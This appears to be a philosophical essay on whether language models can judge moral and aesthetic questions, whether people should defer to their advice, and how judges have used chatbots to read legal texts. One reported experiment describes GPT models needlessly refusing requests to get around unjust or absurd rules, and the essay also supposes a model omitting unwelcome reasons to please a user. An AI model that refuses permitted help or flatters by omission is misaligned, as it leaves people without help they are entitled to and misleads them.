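Lazar distinguishes two kinds of competence. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and practical competence is being disposed to act on them. A lecturer may teach an excellent course on honesty yet falsify his expense claims, while his grandmother, who has never read any philosophy, always returns extra change.

Lazar thinks current models are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". He suggests that sceptics ask one of the best models about a personal dilemma or a question of public policy, and predicts that its answer will be more sophisticated and sensible than most people's. This is plausible for written cases, and the lists of considerations support it. But the direct comparison with people used only twelve cases, and people did better than several models once the cases were noisy. Lazar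 also says that anyone who has described a real situation in under 500 words has already noticed most of what matters. His group has begun testing models on video clips, but so far without a human group for comparison.

Lazar's claims about practical competence are much more modest. In an experiment he ran with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, users asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed, and Grok helped almost indiscriminately, even with some harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing between these cases. Lazar attributes the needless refusals to post-training because he thinks the models can recognize when a rule has no authority.

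Practical competence matters even for a system that only answers questions, because answering is an action and a model can do it for bad reasons. If the engineer says that she hopes her career was worth it, a model may identify the strongest reasons for doubt but leave them out because she wouldn't like them. This would be a failure to act on those reasons.

### Models as critics

Agreement is harder to interpret in art, where even Hume expected faultless judges to disagree sometimes. Still, the early results were poor. For *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had ten creative writers apply fourteen yes-or-no tests to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. The models' stories passed far fewer tests. When the researchers used models as judges, no model's verdicts correlated positively with the writers'.

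A year later, Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu collected 4,729 judgements of writing quality for *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025). Most of the leading models they tested barely beat guessing, but models they trained for the task reached 74%. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), ordinary models agreed with human annotators only 53.9% of the time on 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for length and factual accuracy.

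Models have done better at predicting popular taste. *LitBench* (Daniel Fein and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the story that readers preferred 73% of the time, and models trained for the task reached 78%. The gain from training suggests that the stories contained information predictive of readers' preferences that general-purpose models hadn't learned to use. All these models are at least a year old, and current ones may well be better.

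Models that act as judges also have known biases. Kilov and colleagues list a preference for longer answers, for answers in a particular position, and for text the judge itself produced. The last bias is a particular problem for Altman's hope that people's judgements of which poems are 10s could supply a signal to an AI. If developers used a model in place of those people, and it favoured text in its own style, they would be training the next model to write more in that style.

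Kilov and colleagues suggest that researchers could extend their stability test to aesthetic judgement. The test would need changes that make no artistic difference, and few changes to a poem's text are safe if Sibley was right about how much a small change can matter. It is safer to change what readers are told about the author. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (2025), Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin took passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, and sometimes swapped the authorship labels. A human label raised people's preference for a passage by 13.7 percentage points and models' preference by 34.3 points. So a model may favour machine-written text when it is unlabelled and rate it lower when it is labelled as machine-written. Neither tendency has much to do with the quality of the writing, although some critics would say that it matters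 who wrote a poem.

### What competence without feeling would show

Lazar asks whether a morally competent machine that felt nothing would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. The machine would be a problem for anyone who says that a judge must feel something to understand what is wrong with cruelty, but not for sentimentalists who hold only that moral facts involve human responses. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that nothing in the concept of moral competence rules out such a machine. To be morally competent, it would have to form judgements and limit its own actions in the light of many different moral norms, and do so reliably in new circumstances. The paper doesn't claim that any current system can do this.

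A sentimentalist can reply that the machine would have inherited its judgements from people who feel. A man born without a sense of smell who has read ten thousand recipes and restaurant reviews might know that anchovies improve a lamb stew, and might even invent a good dish. He could do so only because other people had tasted things and recorded what they liked, so nobody would conclude that flavour has nothing to do with tasting. Likewise, if nobody had ever been horrified by cruelty, a model would have had no condemnation of it to learn from.

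This reply seems right about where the model's judgements come from, but it means that feeling is necessary somewhere in the history of moral judgement, not in each judge. Roskies's patients with brain damage could be said to have cared once, whereas the model never did. A sentimentalist who gives this reply therefore has to give up the claim that every judge must have cared at some time.

The sentimentalist's reply would be hard to refute even if a model made a moral discovery, because almost any such discovery could be traced to human feeling. Suppose a model had learned only from writers who approved of caning children, and it concluded that caning was cruel. It would not have copied that verdict from anyone. But the same writers might have pitied beaten horses, and the sentimentalist could say that the model had extended their pity to a case they had overlooked. The model's conclusion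 would also fit a realist explanation, in which the writers had detected a fact about suffering through their pity and the model had learned that fact from them.

Lazar also raises the opposite possibility, that a model's moral judgements might depend on internal states that work like emotions. This could support sentimentalism. Researchers might test it by suppressing the directions for emotions in a model's activations and checking whether its moral judgements got worse while its arithmetic stayed the same. Even if they found this, they would have to rule out that the model had just misunderstood the facts of the cases. Moral cases often involve frightened or grieving people, and a model that could no longer represent fear might misjudge a case because it had missed that a child was afraid.

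## Whether to take a machine's word on a question of value

A nurse who wonders whether to tell a dying man that his son is in prison might ask a model and get the answer that she should keep quiet. Even if that answer is right, whether she may adopt it because it came from the model is a separate question. It isn't foolish to take the dose a good pharmacist recommends, even if the pharmacist has made a mistake, but a person who gets the right dose from a stranger on a bus has just been lucky.

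Deference means adopting a judgement because someone else made it, without understanding the reasons for it. Hardly anyone minds deferring to pharmacists, but deference about right and wrong, or about beauty, bothers many people, and did long before anyone could ask a machine.

### Borrowing a moral opinion

Suppose a man becomes a vegan only because a friend who teaches philosophy told him it was right. Even if the friend is wise and the man is now right, something seems to be missing, and the British philosopher Alison Hills thinks it is understanding. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) reports her argument that people can learn from an authority *that* an act is wrong but have to work out for themselves *why*. Knowing why helps them judge new cases. A boy who has learned only that he mustn't take his friend's bike may not know what to think about using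 his friend's password.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai collect other objections. Robert Howell argues that virtue takes practice, which people who defer don't get. Iskra Fileva argues that everyone owes it to their community to use their own moral judgement, and that people who leave this to others are free-riding. People who defer also risk following a mistaken authority.

Deferring has drawbacks, but refusing to defer can have them too, and other people may suffer for it. Suppose the nurse judges cases like this one correctly 70 times in 100, and an older colleague does so 85 times. If the nurse always follows her own judgement, she will treat 30 patients in 100 wrongly, but if she follows her colleague's, she will treat only 15 wrongly. If she got the dying man's case wrong, it would be hard to justify this to him by saying that she was developing her character. The philosopher David Enoch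 argues that someone who won't defer in such a case exposes others to extra risk for the sake of her own moral independence.

This seems right if the nurse knows the numbers, but it isn't obvious how she could. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that we can check a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but have no independent check on a supposed moral expert. The nurse can compare her colleague's judgements only with her own, which are the ones she has reason to doubt. She does have some evidence if she remembers disagreeing with her colleague and later deciding that her colleague was right.

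She can also look for faults she can detect without knowing the right answers. In the experiment by Tennant and colleagues, models reversed their advice in 13–22% of cases when the order of the two reasons was switched. If each case has one right answer, every reversal includes one piece of wrong advice, so these models were wrong at least 6.5–11% of the time, averaged over the two orders. The true error rate could be higher, since advice that stays the same can also be wrong.

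Enoch's argument therefore gets stronger as models improve. If Lazar is right that models already reason about morals better than the median person, deferring to them could lower many people's risk of wronging someone. Nobody has the data to say which people would benefit, or on which questions.

### Borrowing a verdict on beauty

Deferring to others about beauty also seems odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) restricts the puzzle to pure testimony, in which a speaker says that a painting is beautiful and gives no reasons. Pessimists hold that nobody can legitimately form an aesthetic judgement on that basis, and optimists that people sometimes can. The acquaintance principle, which requires first-hand experience of the thing judged, can't explain why moral and aesthetic deference both seem odd, since nobody has to witness a theft to judge it wrong.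 A requirement to understand why something is wrong or beautiful might explain both.

In *Beauty and Testimony*, Hopkins (2000) compares two things a friend might say after a trip to northern Spain. If she says that the regional flag is a certain shade of purple, her listener now knows its colour. If she says that the Picos de Europa mountains are beautiful, he has a reason to book a holiday there, but it seems too much to say that he *knows* they are beautiful.

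Hopkins explains the difference by distinguishing two ways of learning from what people say. Usually a listener inherits the speaker's grounds, which philosophers call transmission. Once the friend has described the flag, her having seen it supports the listener's belief as well as her own. But a listener can also treat a remark as evidence, like the reading on a gauge, and estimate from the speaker's record how likely it is to be true. Hopkins thinks testimony about beauty generally works only as evidence, and usually as weak evidence, because people disagree about beauty so much. He allows for an exception when the speaker's taste has always matched the listener's.

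Hopkins also thinks that opinions about beauty don't strengthen one another as other reports do. A police inspector who hears several unsure witnesses say that a robber wore red can be surer of it than any of them. But if several people are inclined to think a lush, romantic painting is beautiful, and each has doubts, Hopkins thinks that someone who hears from all of them has no better grounds for calling it beautiful than any one of them. If so, a model gains little as a critic from having read thousands of critics. But the viewers in his example all doubt the painting because of the same features, so their opinions aren't independent. Witnesses who all saw the robber under the same red street lamp wouldn't strengthen one another's reports much either. Robson's test of time relies on critics from very different periods, and their agreement seems to count for more.

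The exception for matching taste is more favorable to machines. A system that had correctly predicted how much one listener would enjoy each of four hundred albums would be an excellent guide to whether they would like the next one. Nguyen (2023), in *Art as a Shelter from Science*, accepts that people might justifiably use a machine-learning network to predict which action films will be awesome. He thinks people avoid borrowing verdicts for another reason, which is that appreciating art is something like a game. Someone who copies the answers to a crossword gets a correct grid but misses the point of doing one. Nguyen thinks people likewise want to look, feel and judge art for themselves, and have adopted a social norm that protects this activity. They drop the norm when they mainly want the result, as when they follow a recipe that is guaranteed to work.

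If Nguyen is right, a model's verdict on a poem is a kind of spoiler, even when it is reliable. An editor with nine thousand submissions could still use such verdicts to decide what to read first.

The same explanation won't work for morality. A nurse who ignored better advice because she enjoyed working things out for herself would endanger her patients. Enoch's argument doesn't apply to most judgements of beauty either, because a reader who misjudges a sonnet hurts nobody. The retired engineer's question about her career partly resembles both cases, since it matters to her far more than a sonnet would, but a wrong answer puts nobody else at risk. She presumably wanted to see how the bridges and the missed evenings fit together, and a bare "yes, it was worth it" would probably give her little of that.

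### A father, a mortgage and a car

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that moral advice from a machine has a further defect, even if the advice is good. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he compares three people who each rely on advice.

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue treatment, Zack will probably live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam loves his father and can't decide. He consults a phone app that very accurately reproduces what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps easily that night.

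Brian uses an app to work out what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. Charles's car makes a funny noise, so he takes it to a garage a friend recommends and follows the mechanic's advice without further thought.

Adam seems shallow, but Brian and Charles don't. If Brian's app turns out to be wrong, he can console himself that he acted sensibly on the information he had. Adam can't, because any remorse he feels will be about what *he* decided to do to his father. Sparrow argues that a sum or an engine fault is the same problem for whoever deals with it, so another person can take it over, whereas a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. He still thinks Adam can choose wrongly, since otherwise there would be nothing to agonise about.

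Adam's story is jarring in large part because he sleeps so well. He would look equally shallow if he had asked a real panel of ethicists and followed their advice with just as little thought, and much less so if he had argued with the app, phoned his aunt and lain awake over the decision. The comparison of the three men is therefore a good case against handing over a moral decision to anyone, but not against machines in particular.

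For that, Sparrow borrows an idea from Raimond Gaita, another Australian philosopher. Gaita observes that some people have something to say on a subject and others don't, even if both use the same words. Suppose a woman who nursed her own father for two years tells Adam that he won't regret the time he spends at the bedside. Her assurance carries a weight that it wouldn't have from a cheerful neighbour. Her life shows that she understands what is at stake, and she speaks as someone who may have to answer for what she says. In Gaita's phrase, she stands behind her words. Sparrow adds that a sentiment can be profound when a person of great moral character expresses it but banal when printed on a tea towel.

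A machine has no such life behind its words, and no face or voice to show others whether it is serious. Sparrow concludes that we couldn't tell a wise machine from a foolish one, so neither word applies to machines. He also concludes that a machine can give moral advice only in the way a book can.

That is a larger concession than Sparrow seems to intend, because people have got a great deal of moral help from books. He says that some advice, such as an explanation of expected utility, is worth the same whoever gives it, though he thinks it often leaves people unmoved. Adam can tell from the woman's life that her account of what comes afterwards is first-hand and that she means what she says. A model has learned from what many people wrote after making decisions like his, so it can pass on part of what they know, though he can't tell whose experience he is hearing about. If Sparrow is right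 about machines, it can't show Adam that it means what it says. How much Adam loses by this depends partly on whether he wants information or company.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, answers Sparrow with a different version of Adam's story. An AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is distressed and can't decide, and time is running out. He considers tossing a coin, then realises that nobody knew his father better than he did, and that Hal knows him best. So he asks Hal what he should do in light of his own values and his father's. Gogoshin thinks that this Adam deserves no criticism, and that he remains as responsible for the decision as he would be after consulting a person. On the tea towel, she replies that someone might read a message on one and decide to live by it while knowing nothing about who printed it.

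The reply about the tea towel is good because it shows that words can deserve attention without a life behind them. Hal is less convincing. It offers a detached statement, and such statements give no answer where a person's values don't settle the matter, which may be why Adam is stuck. Predicting a choice is also different from advising on it. If Adam tends to avoid painful decisions, Hal could correctly predict that he will put this one off, but that gives him no reason to do so. The values of his father, Zack, may not settle the matter either. In Sparrow's story, Zack was a utilitarian philosopher who argued that people should do what is best for the greatest number but often favoured his own family.

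### The testimony gap

Sparrow's argument about standing behind one's words concerned moral advice. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) extends it to everything a machine appears to tell people.

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
2. A machine cannot be responsible for what it does.
3. So a machine cannot assert anything.
4. Words that nobody asserts do not, by themselves, give anyone a reason to believe or do anything.
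5. So a machine's output gives people a reason only where some person answers for it.

Sparrow and Flenady take the first step of their argument from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper commits herself to saying that it conducts electricity and isn't aluminium, and other people may hold her to this. Claims also commit the speaker to action. A two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire doesn't really mean it, because he isn't about to grab his favourite toy and run. Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell, but the parrot hasn't told her so. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like the squawks.

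For the second step, that machines aren't responsible, they appeal to wide agreement among writers on AI ethics. They explain this by arguing that we can make sense of responsibility only for beings that could feel remorse, and that we can tell remorse from, say, irritation only by faces, voices and bodies. Readers who reject this explanation can still accept the argument if they have another reason to think machines aren't responsible.

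Thermometers are an obvious difficulty for Sparrow and Flenady. A thermometer asserts nothing, yet a reading of 39.5°C is an excellent reason to phone a doctor. They would reply that people who think they are relying on a machine are nearly always relying on other people who have vouched for it, such as its manufacturer or a regulator. But suppose a castaway finds an unmarked thermometer on a beach. She marks where the liquid stops in melting ice and in boiling water, divides the gap into a hundred equal parts, and uses the scale to check whether she has a fever. She plainly has a reason to believe the reading, even though nobody has vouched for the thermometer.

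They can answer that the castaway herself vouches for it. They accept that a person may observe a machine over time, conclude that it is reliable and form beliefs from its outputs, provided she takes responsibility for doing so. This saves step 5 but makes it a much less dramatic claim. If the listener herself can vouch for the output, she can get reasons from any instrument she has tested.

Hopkins's distinction helps to show what is left of the argument. If machines can't assert anything, nobody can inherit grounds from a machine as the traveller's friend inherits her sighting of the flag, but people can still treat its output as evidence. This limit hardly matters for a mortgage calculator, because its output is very good evidence. It matters a great deal for questions of value, because treating an output as evidence requires a record of past success and, as McGrath argued, ethics has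 nothing like melting ice to test an adviser against. The testimony gap is therefore most serious for questions of value, though the argument isn't specifically about value.

Another person could try to vouch for the machine. Sparrow and Flenady say that someone who does this usually needs a way to tell whether the machine is working properly and some standing among her peers, such as a record of sound judgement. A hospital ethicist who had read two thousand of a model's answers to nurses might be able to vouch for its answers to similar questions. She would be relying on her own judgement in doing so, and if an answer turned out badly, "the machine said so" would be an excuse, not a justification. It is harder to think who could vouch for a model that tells a retired engineer her career was worth it.

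The first step is also open to doubt. If a five-year-old runs in and says that Grandpa has fallen off the ladder, she has told her parents something, though nobody would hold her fully responsible for the claim. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that she is partly responsible, since she would be in trouble if she had made it up. But then responsibility comes in degrees, and a machine might have a little of it. They also say that ChatGPT can report what follows from something being red but can't stop at a red light. That contrast is weaker now that models work as agents, which may report an error in a program and then fix it. But nobody can punish such an agent for lying about the error, so their main point stands.

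None of this affects reasons that a listener can check for herself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give the example of Rahij, who can tell his colleague Sonja that it is raining or point at the window. If he points, she relies on her own eyes, so his honesty doesn't matter. He also has a running joke that she has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake, though he never sincerely asserted that there was one. Similarly, if the nurse reads a model's question about whether the dying man keeps asking for his son, she can see for herself why that matters. But she can check only what is in the model's answer, and an answer can mislead by leaving something out.

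### What people do with the advice

Researchers can test whether people use a machine's advice as Sonja uses the window. Landes, Francis and Everett ran three UK studies with everyday dilemmas, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026). In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. The advice, which GPT-4o had written in advance, was four sentences long and took one side.

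| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT or from a man with a PhD in philosophy | 189 | Selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish than generous advice did, and the supposed source made no detectable difference |
| Whether the AI had earlier given useful advice or nonsense | 490 | Answers moved by 18.5 points on average, and the AI's record made no detectable difference |
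| Whether selfish advice came with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones | 663 | Good reasons persuaded people no more than none did, and absurd ones pushed them the other way |

In the second study, the AI gave some participants obviously nonsensical answers. When one asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People who got such answers gave the AI terrible ratings. Its later advice about the dilemma still shifted their judgments as much as everyone else's, though they said afterwards that they would be less willing to follow it.

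That might be reasonable, since a poor adviser can still make a good point. The third study tested whether the reasons given in the advice were what persuaded people. Advice that recommended selling the laptop for more money and then merely restated the situation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and advice with proper reasons did not do detectably better. An absurd version, which warned that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points towards the generous option, though the researchers hadn't predicted this and treat it with caution. People who had read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, even though they hadn't moved detectably further.

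Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. This fits the results, but the dilemmas may have left little for reasons to add. The main reason for the selfish option, that $300 is more than $200, was obvious before the AI gave any advice. Good reasons might matter more when they point out something people had overlooked. The effects were also limited, since people in the third study who got good reasons or none still favoured the generous option on average after reading the advice.

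Another experiment seems at first to show that people resist moral judgements from machines. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from thirty people and two models in the GPT-3.5 family. About 230 participants then read answers with their justifications, guessed whether each came from a person or an AI, and said whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess, and were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one.

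On questions with no moral content, participants agreed more with answers written by people. In dilemmas where they would have to do the harm themselves, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, they agreed more with the AI's answers, though this was clear only for the newer model. Yet overall they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of the actual source. Shortening one model's answers and adding typos made them harder to identify as AI-written but didn't remove this pattern.

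Garcia and colleagues call the pattern an anti-AI bias. But participants formed their own beliefs about the source of each answer, so some may have guessed that an answer came from a machine *because* they disliked it. Landes and colleagues assigned the supposed source at random and found no detectable effect on how far advice influenced people, which gives that reading some support. The two experiments measured different things, though, and the models that Garcia and colleagues used are now very old. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), an earlier study with GPT-4, found that people rated the model's moral answers above human ones on several dimensions and still identified the source more often than chance. The higher quality of the model's answers may even have helped people identify them.

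If these results hold for current models, a notice that advice comes from an AI won't do much to stop people from deferring to it. Their distrust won't do much either, since participants who rated the AI as less trustworthy still followed its advice.

### Verdicts and considerations

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish two designs for an artificial moral adviser. An "authority machine" gives verdicts, such as "order the vegan pizza instead of the steak". An "inspiration machine" offers questions and considerations, such as why someone might choose the vegan pizza, and leaves the decision to the user. They prefer inspiration machines, partly because people lose skills they don't use. Drivers who always follow a satnav get worse at finding their way, which may be acceptable, but losing the ability to make moral judgements would be much more serious.

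They also criticise a compromise in which users enter their own values and the system works out what follows. People already tend to think their values are better than other people's, so they would have little reason to question advice based on them. Users might also feel that they had finished their moral thinking once they had filled in the settings.

An inspiration machine has to get people to take its questions seriously without deferring to it. If Rahij asks Sonja whether she ran the right statistical tests, she laughs. If Billy, who knows a lot about statistics, asks the same thing, she goes back and checks. People could easily ignore a machine with Rahij's standing, while one with Billy's might tempt them to stop checking for themselves.

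An adviser that leaves out the verdict still influences the user. "Are you sure you want the steak?" implies that she should choose something else, and even the order of a list can sway her answer. But a user who is given only considerations must at least finish weighing them herself, whereas the participants in the laptop study could simply adopt the recommendation.

Weighing considerations also takes time, and the user isn't always the person with the most to lose. If the nurse has ten minutes before the dying man's family arrives, and good grounds to think that a model judges such cases better than she does, Enoch's argument supports taking its verdict. A long series of probing questions might improve her judgement but leave the patient worse off. The engineer has no deadline and wants to understand her own life, so considerations would probably help her more than a verdict.

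It is unknown whether considerations alone would help people understand, because every version of the advice in the three UK studies included a recommendation. Drawing on Hills's account, researchers could test this by giving some people a verdict and others only considerations, then returning a week later with a new dilemma that depended on the same reasons in a different setting. People who had understood those reasons should recognise them without help, while people who had merely gone along with a verdict would have little to apply.

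## Asking a model what a legal text means

Someone who loses a lawsuit must accept the judge's reading of the text, whereas a nurse can ignore a model's advice. Courts decide what words mean every day and publish their reasons, so law has the best-documented cases of people asking a language model to help decide what a text means.

### A trampoline and a gun

The trampoline case began when a customer sued James Snell, who had installed the trampoline. His insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only landscaping. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled against Snell because of his insurance application. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately about the word "landscaping". As a textualist, he thinks judges should read legal words as ordinary readers would. Dictionaries hadn't helped him,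 as Scher (2025) recounts in *Beyond Words*. One definition required landscaping to be natural, which would exclude walkways and accent lights. Another required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard.

Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "as a lark", for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer included practical as well as aesthetic changes, which matched his own sense of the word. When he asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes.

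A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, the same court heard the case of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. Federal guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what that phrase ordinarily means. The answers varied in wording but consistently required bodily contact or some device. That definition favoured Deleon, since pointing a gun involves neither. But the court held that he had physically restrained the cashier by leaving no choice except to stay put and comply, and Newsom agreed with the majority in full.

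Newsom treated the models' answers as one piece of evidence alongside dictionaries and his own knowledge of English, so the answers did not decide either case. He insisted that no judge should apply such an answer mechanically. He gave the answers some weight because models are trained on a very wide range of everyday writing and because a judge can publish the exact question and answer, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another.

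In 2025 Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals cited Newsom in a dissent in *Ross v. United States*. The majority had overturned a woman's conviction for animal cruelty because nobody had proved that more than an hour in a car on a hot day would harm her dog. Deahl thought the harm was common knowledge. When he asked ChatGPT about harm to dogs, it answered with an unequivocal yes for the hot car, but only "it depends" for a German shepherd left outside in the cold. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein point out in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that Deahl's question isn't really one of interpretation, because it was about dogs and not about a word.

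### Meaning as a fact about usage

Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that the most useful way to settle questions of ordinary meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. If he is right, the meaning of "landscaping" is a fact about how people use the word, and a system that values nothing could report it. Hare's hard-bitten man could predict whom others would call kind without valuing kindness himself, and a judge asking about ordinary meaning needs only that kind of prediction.

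But if the speakers split 55 to 45 over the trampoline, the judge still has to decide who pays. American courts often read an unclear insurance policy in the customer's favour because the insurer chose the words. That rule rests on a view about fairness that can't be derived from counting speakers.

It is also uncertain whether models' answers reflect usage at all. Newsom thought they did, mainly because the models had learned from so much text. Grimmelman and colleagues reply that someone could play the same text to a tortoise through a loudspeaker, and the tortoise would be no greater an authority on English afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair, because training adjusts a model until it predicts the text well, which doesn't happen to the tortoise. But good prediction doesn't guarantee good answers about meaning, so Grimmelman and colleagues are right that only tests can settle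 the question.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, suspect that models rely on what people say about language, in dictionaries and online forums, rather than on how people use it. If so, a judge who consults a model instead of dictionaries may still be relying on dictionaries, blended in a way that nobody can inspect.

### What rewording does

Grimmelman and colleagues reran several published experiments and changed details that should have made no difference. One experiment concerned a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Another concerned whether "flood" in an insurance policy included man-made floods. It compared the lists of numbers that models use to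 represent words, to see whether natural or man-made causes were closer to the policy's wording.

| Dispute | What the researchers changed | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscaping | "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" became "whats landscaping mean?" | The trampoline counted twice as often as not | It failed to count six times as often as it counted |
| Divorce | A later version of the same OpenAI model | "Second" filing favoured by more than 100 to 1 | "First" filing favoured by more than 2 to 1 |
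| Divorce | "The … filing" became "the date of the … filing" | "First" twice as likely | "Second" five times as likely |
| Flood | Two technical choices in comparing the words | Natural and man-made causes mixed together | The two kinds largely separate |

The researchers asked ChatGPT each version of the landscaping question 1,000 times. Making the wording more casual reduced the share of definite answers that favoured Snell from about 67% to about 14%. Even with Newsom's exact wording, the outcome depended partly on chance. When ChatGPT's definition happened to end its list of examples with "other features", ChatGPT was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it.

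Newsom's precaution of asking several models several times doesn't remove this problem. When the researchers made the divorce question multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 both favoured option A, whichever filing it named, so two models can agree for a reason unrelated to the contract. The legal scholars Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert add that repeating a question to one model is like asking one person over and over, which doesn't show how much different people would disagree.

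Purushothama and colleagues ran a much larger test. They gave fifteen models 138 invented insurance disputes that more than 1,300 Americans had already judged, and worded the question nine ways. One wording asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", another reversed this to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. The model reached the same outcome under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. With the simplest wording, three models gave the same answer to every dispute.

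The models were somewhat better than these figures suggest. One wording asked whether the model *disagreed* that someone was *not* covered, which would confuse many people, and no one tested people on all nine wordings. GPT-4, the best of the fifteen models, reached the same outcome under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

To compare models with people, the researchers took the probability a model gave to "covered" and subtracted the probability it gave to "not covered":

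Δ = p(covered) − p(not covered)

In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". If a model's probabilities tracked public opinion perfectly, the share of people who thought a policy covered a loss would be 0.5 + 0.5Δ. GPT-4's Δ for this dispute was 0.85, which would mean that 92.5% of people thought she was covered, but 17% did.

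GPT-4 did better overall than this example suggests. With its best wording, Δ accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers and predicted the majority's view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". The 83% is generous, because the researchers used the human answers to choose which values of Δ counted as a yes.

All these models are old, and most had little post-training. Purushothama and colleagues chose them partly to test Newsom's assumption that a model can learn ordinary meaning from a vast amount of text alone. They also cite a later experiment by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5's answers stayed fairly steady under rewording when it reasoned first, but still didn't match people's judgements well. So newer models may be becoming consistent faster than they are coming to agree with people, and a steady answer that differs from what most people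 think could mislead a judge more easily than an erratic one.

### The case for good enough

Newsom had drawn on the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whose article *Generative Interpretation* (2024) is the main defence of the practice. In the passages that Grimmelmann and colleagues quote, they say that courts are short of resources and argue that a model is a cheap, workable aid to a judge, not a replacement, and is good enough for many cases that now involve more expensive methods. It can read an entire contract together with the surrounding documents, whereas a dictionary defines one word at a time. They also suggest that parties could name a model and a method in their contract, which would let them predict the outcome of a dispute without suing.

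On this view a model only has to be better than the alternatives available to a court, and there is some evidence that it is. Purushothama and colleagues describe a study by Martínez, who took questions of ordinary meaning from real US cases and found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of them. He concluded that models could track the public's view at least as well as the court did. Purushothama and colleagues answer that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. But if judges are wrong about ordinary usage just as often, this is an equally strong reason not to rely on them.

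Scher reports a study in which the law professor Jonathan Choi put the same questions of ordinary meaning to eight models and 1,007 people. On a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance, agreement was 0.285 among the people and 0.051 among the models. The people agreed only modestly, but enough to show that they share some sense of what words mean, while one model's answer was almost no help in predicting another's.

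Scher's own test compared GPT-4 Turbo with judges in eight recent appeals. In four of them, the model and the court agreed on whether a legal text was ambiguous. In one of those four, both found the text clear but read it differently. The case concerned a tax on people who "receive" a dead person's property or "have" it on the date of death, and the court had to decide whether the date applied to both verbs. It held that the date clearly applied only to "have", while GPT-4 Turbo was almost certain that it applied to both. The judges also disagreed with each other in three of the eight cases, so agreement with the majority is a poor measure of being right.

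A more practical objection is that anyone can keep rewording a question until a model gives the answer they want. Judges already shop for dictionary definitions, but they have far fewer dictionaries to choose from than ways to phrase a question. Naming a model in the contract wouldn't prevent this unless the parties also fixed the exact wording of the question. To do that they would have to foresee the dispute, and Grimmelmann and colleagues ask why they wouldn't then settle it in the contract.

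### The reading that best justifies the law

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a judge interpreting a law should look for the reading that fits the text and earlier decisions and also shows them in their best moral light. He denied that interpretation is a matter of reporting how people use words. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will. The statute on wills had no provision about murderers, and a survey on the meaning of "will" would not have helped. The court refused him the inheritance on the principle that people shouldn't profit from their own wrongs.

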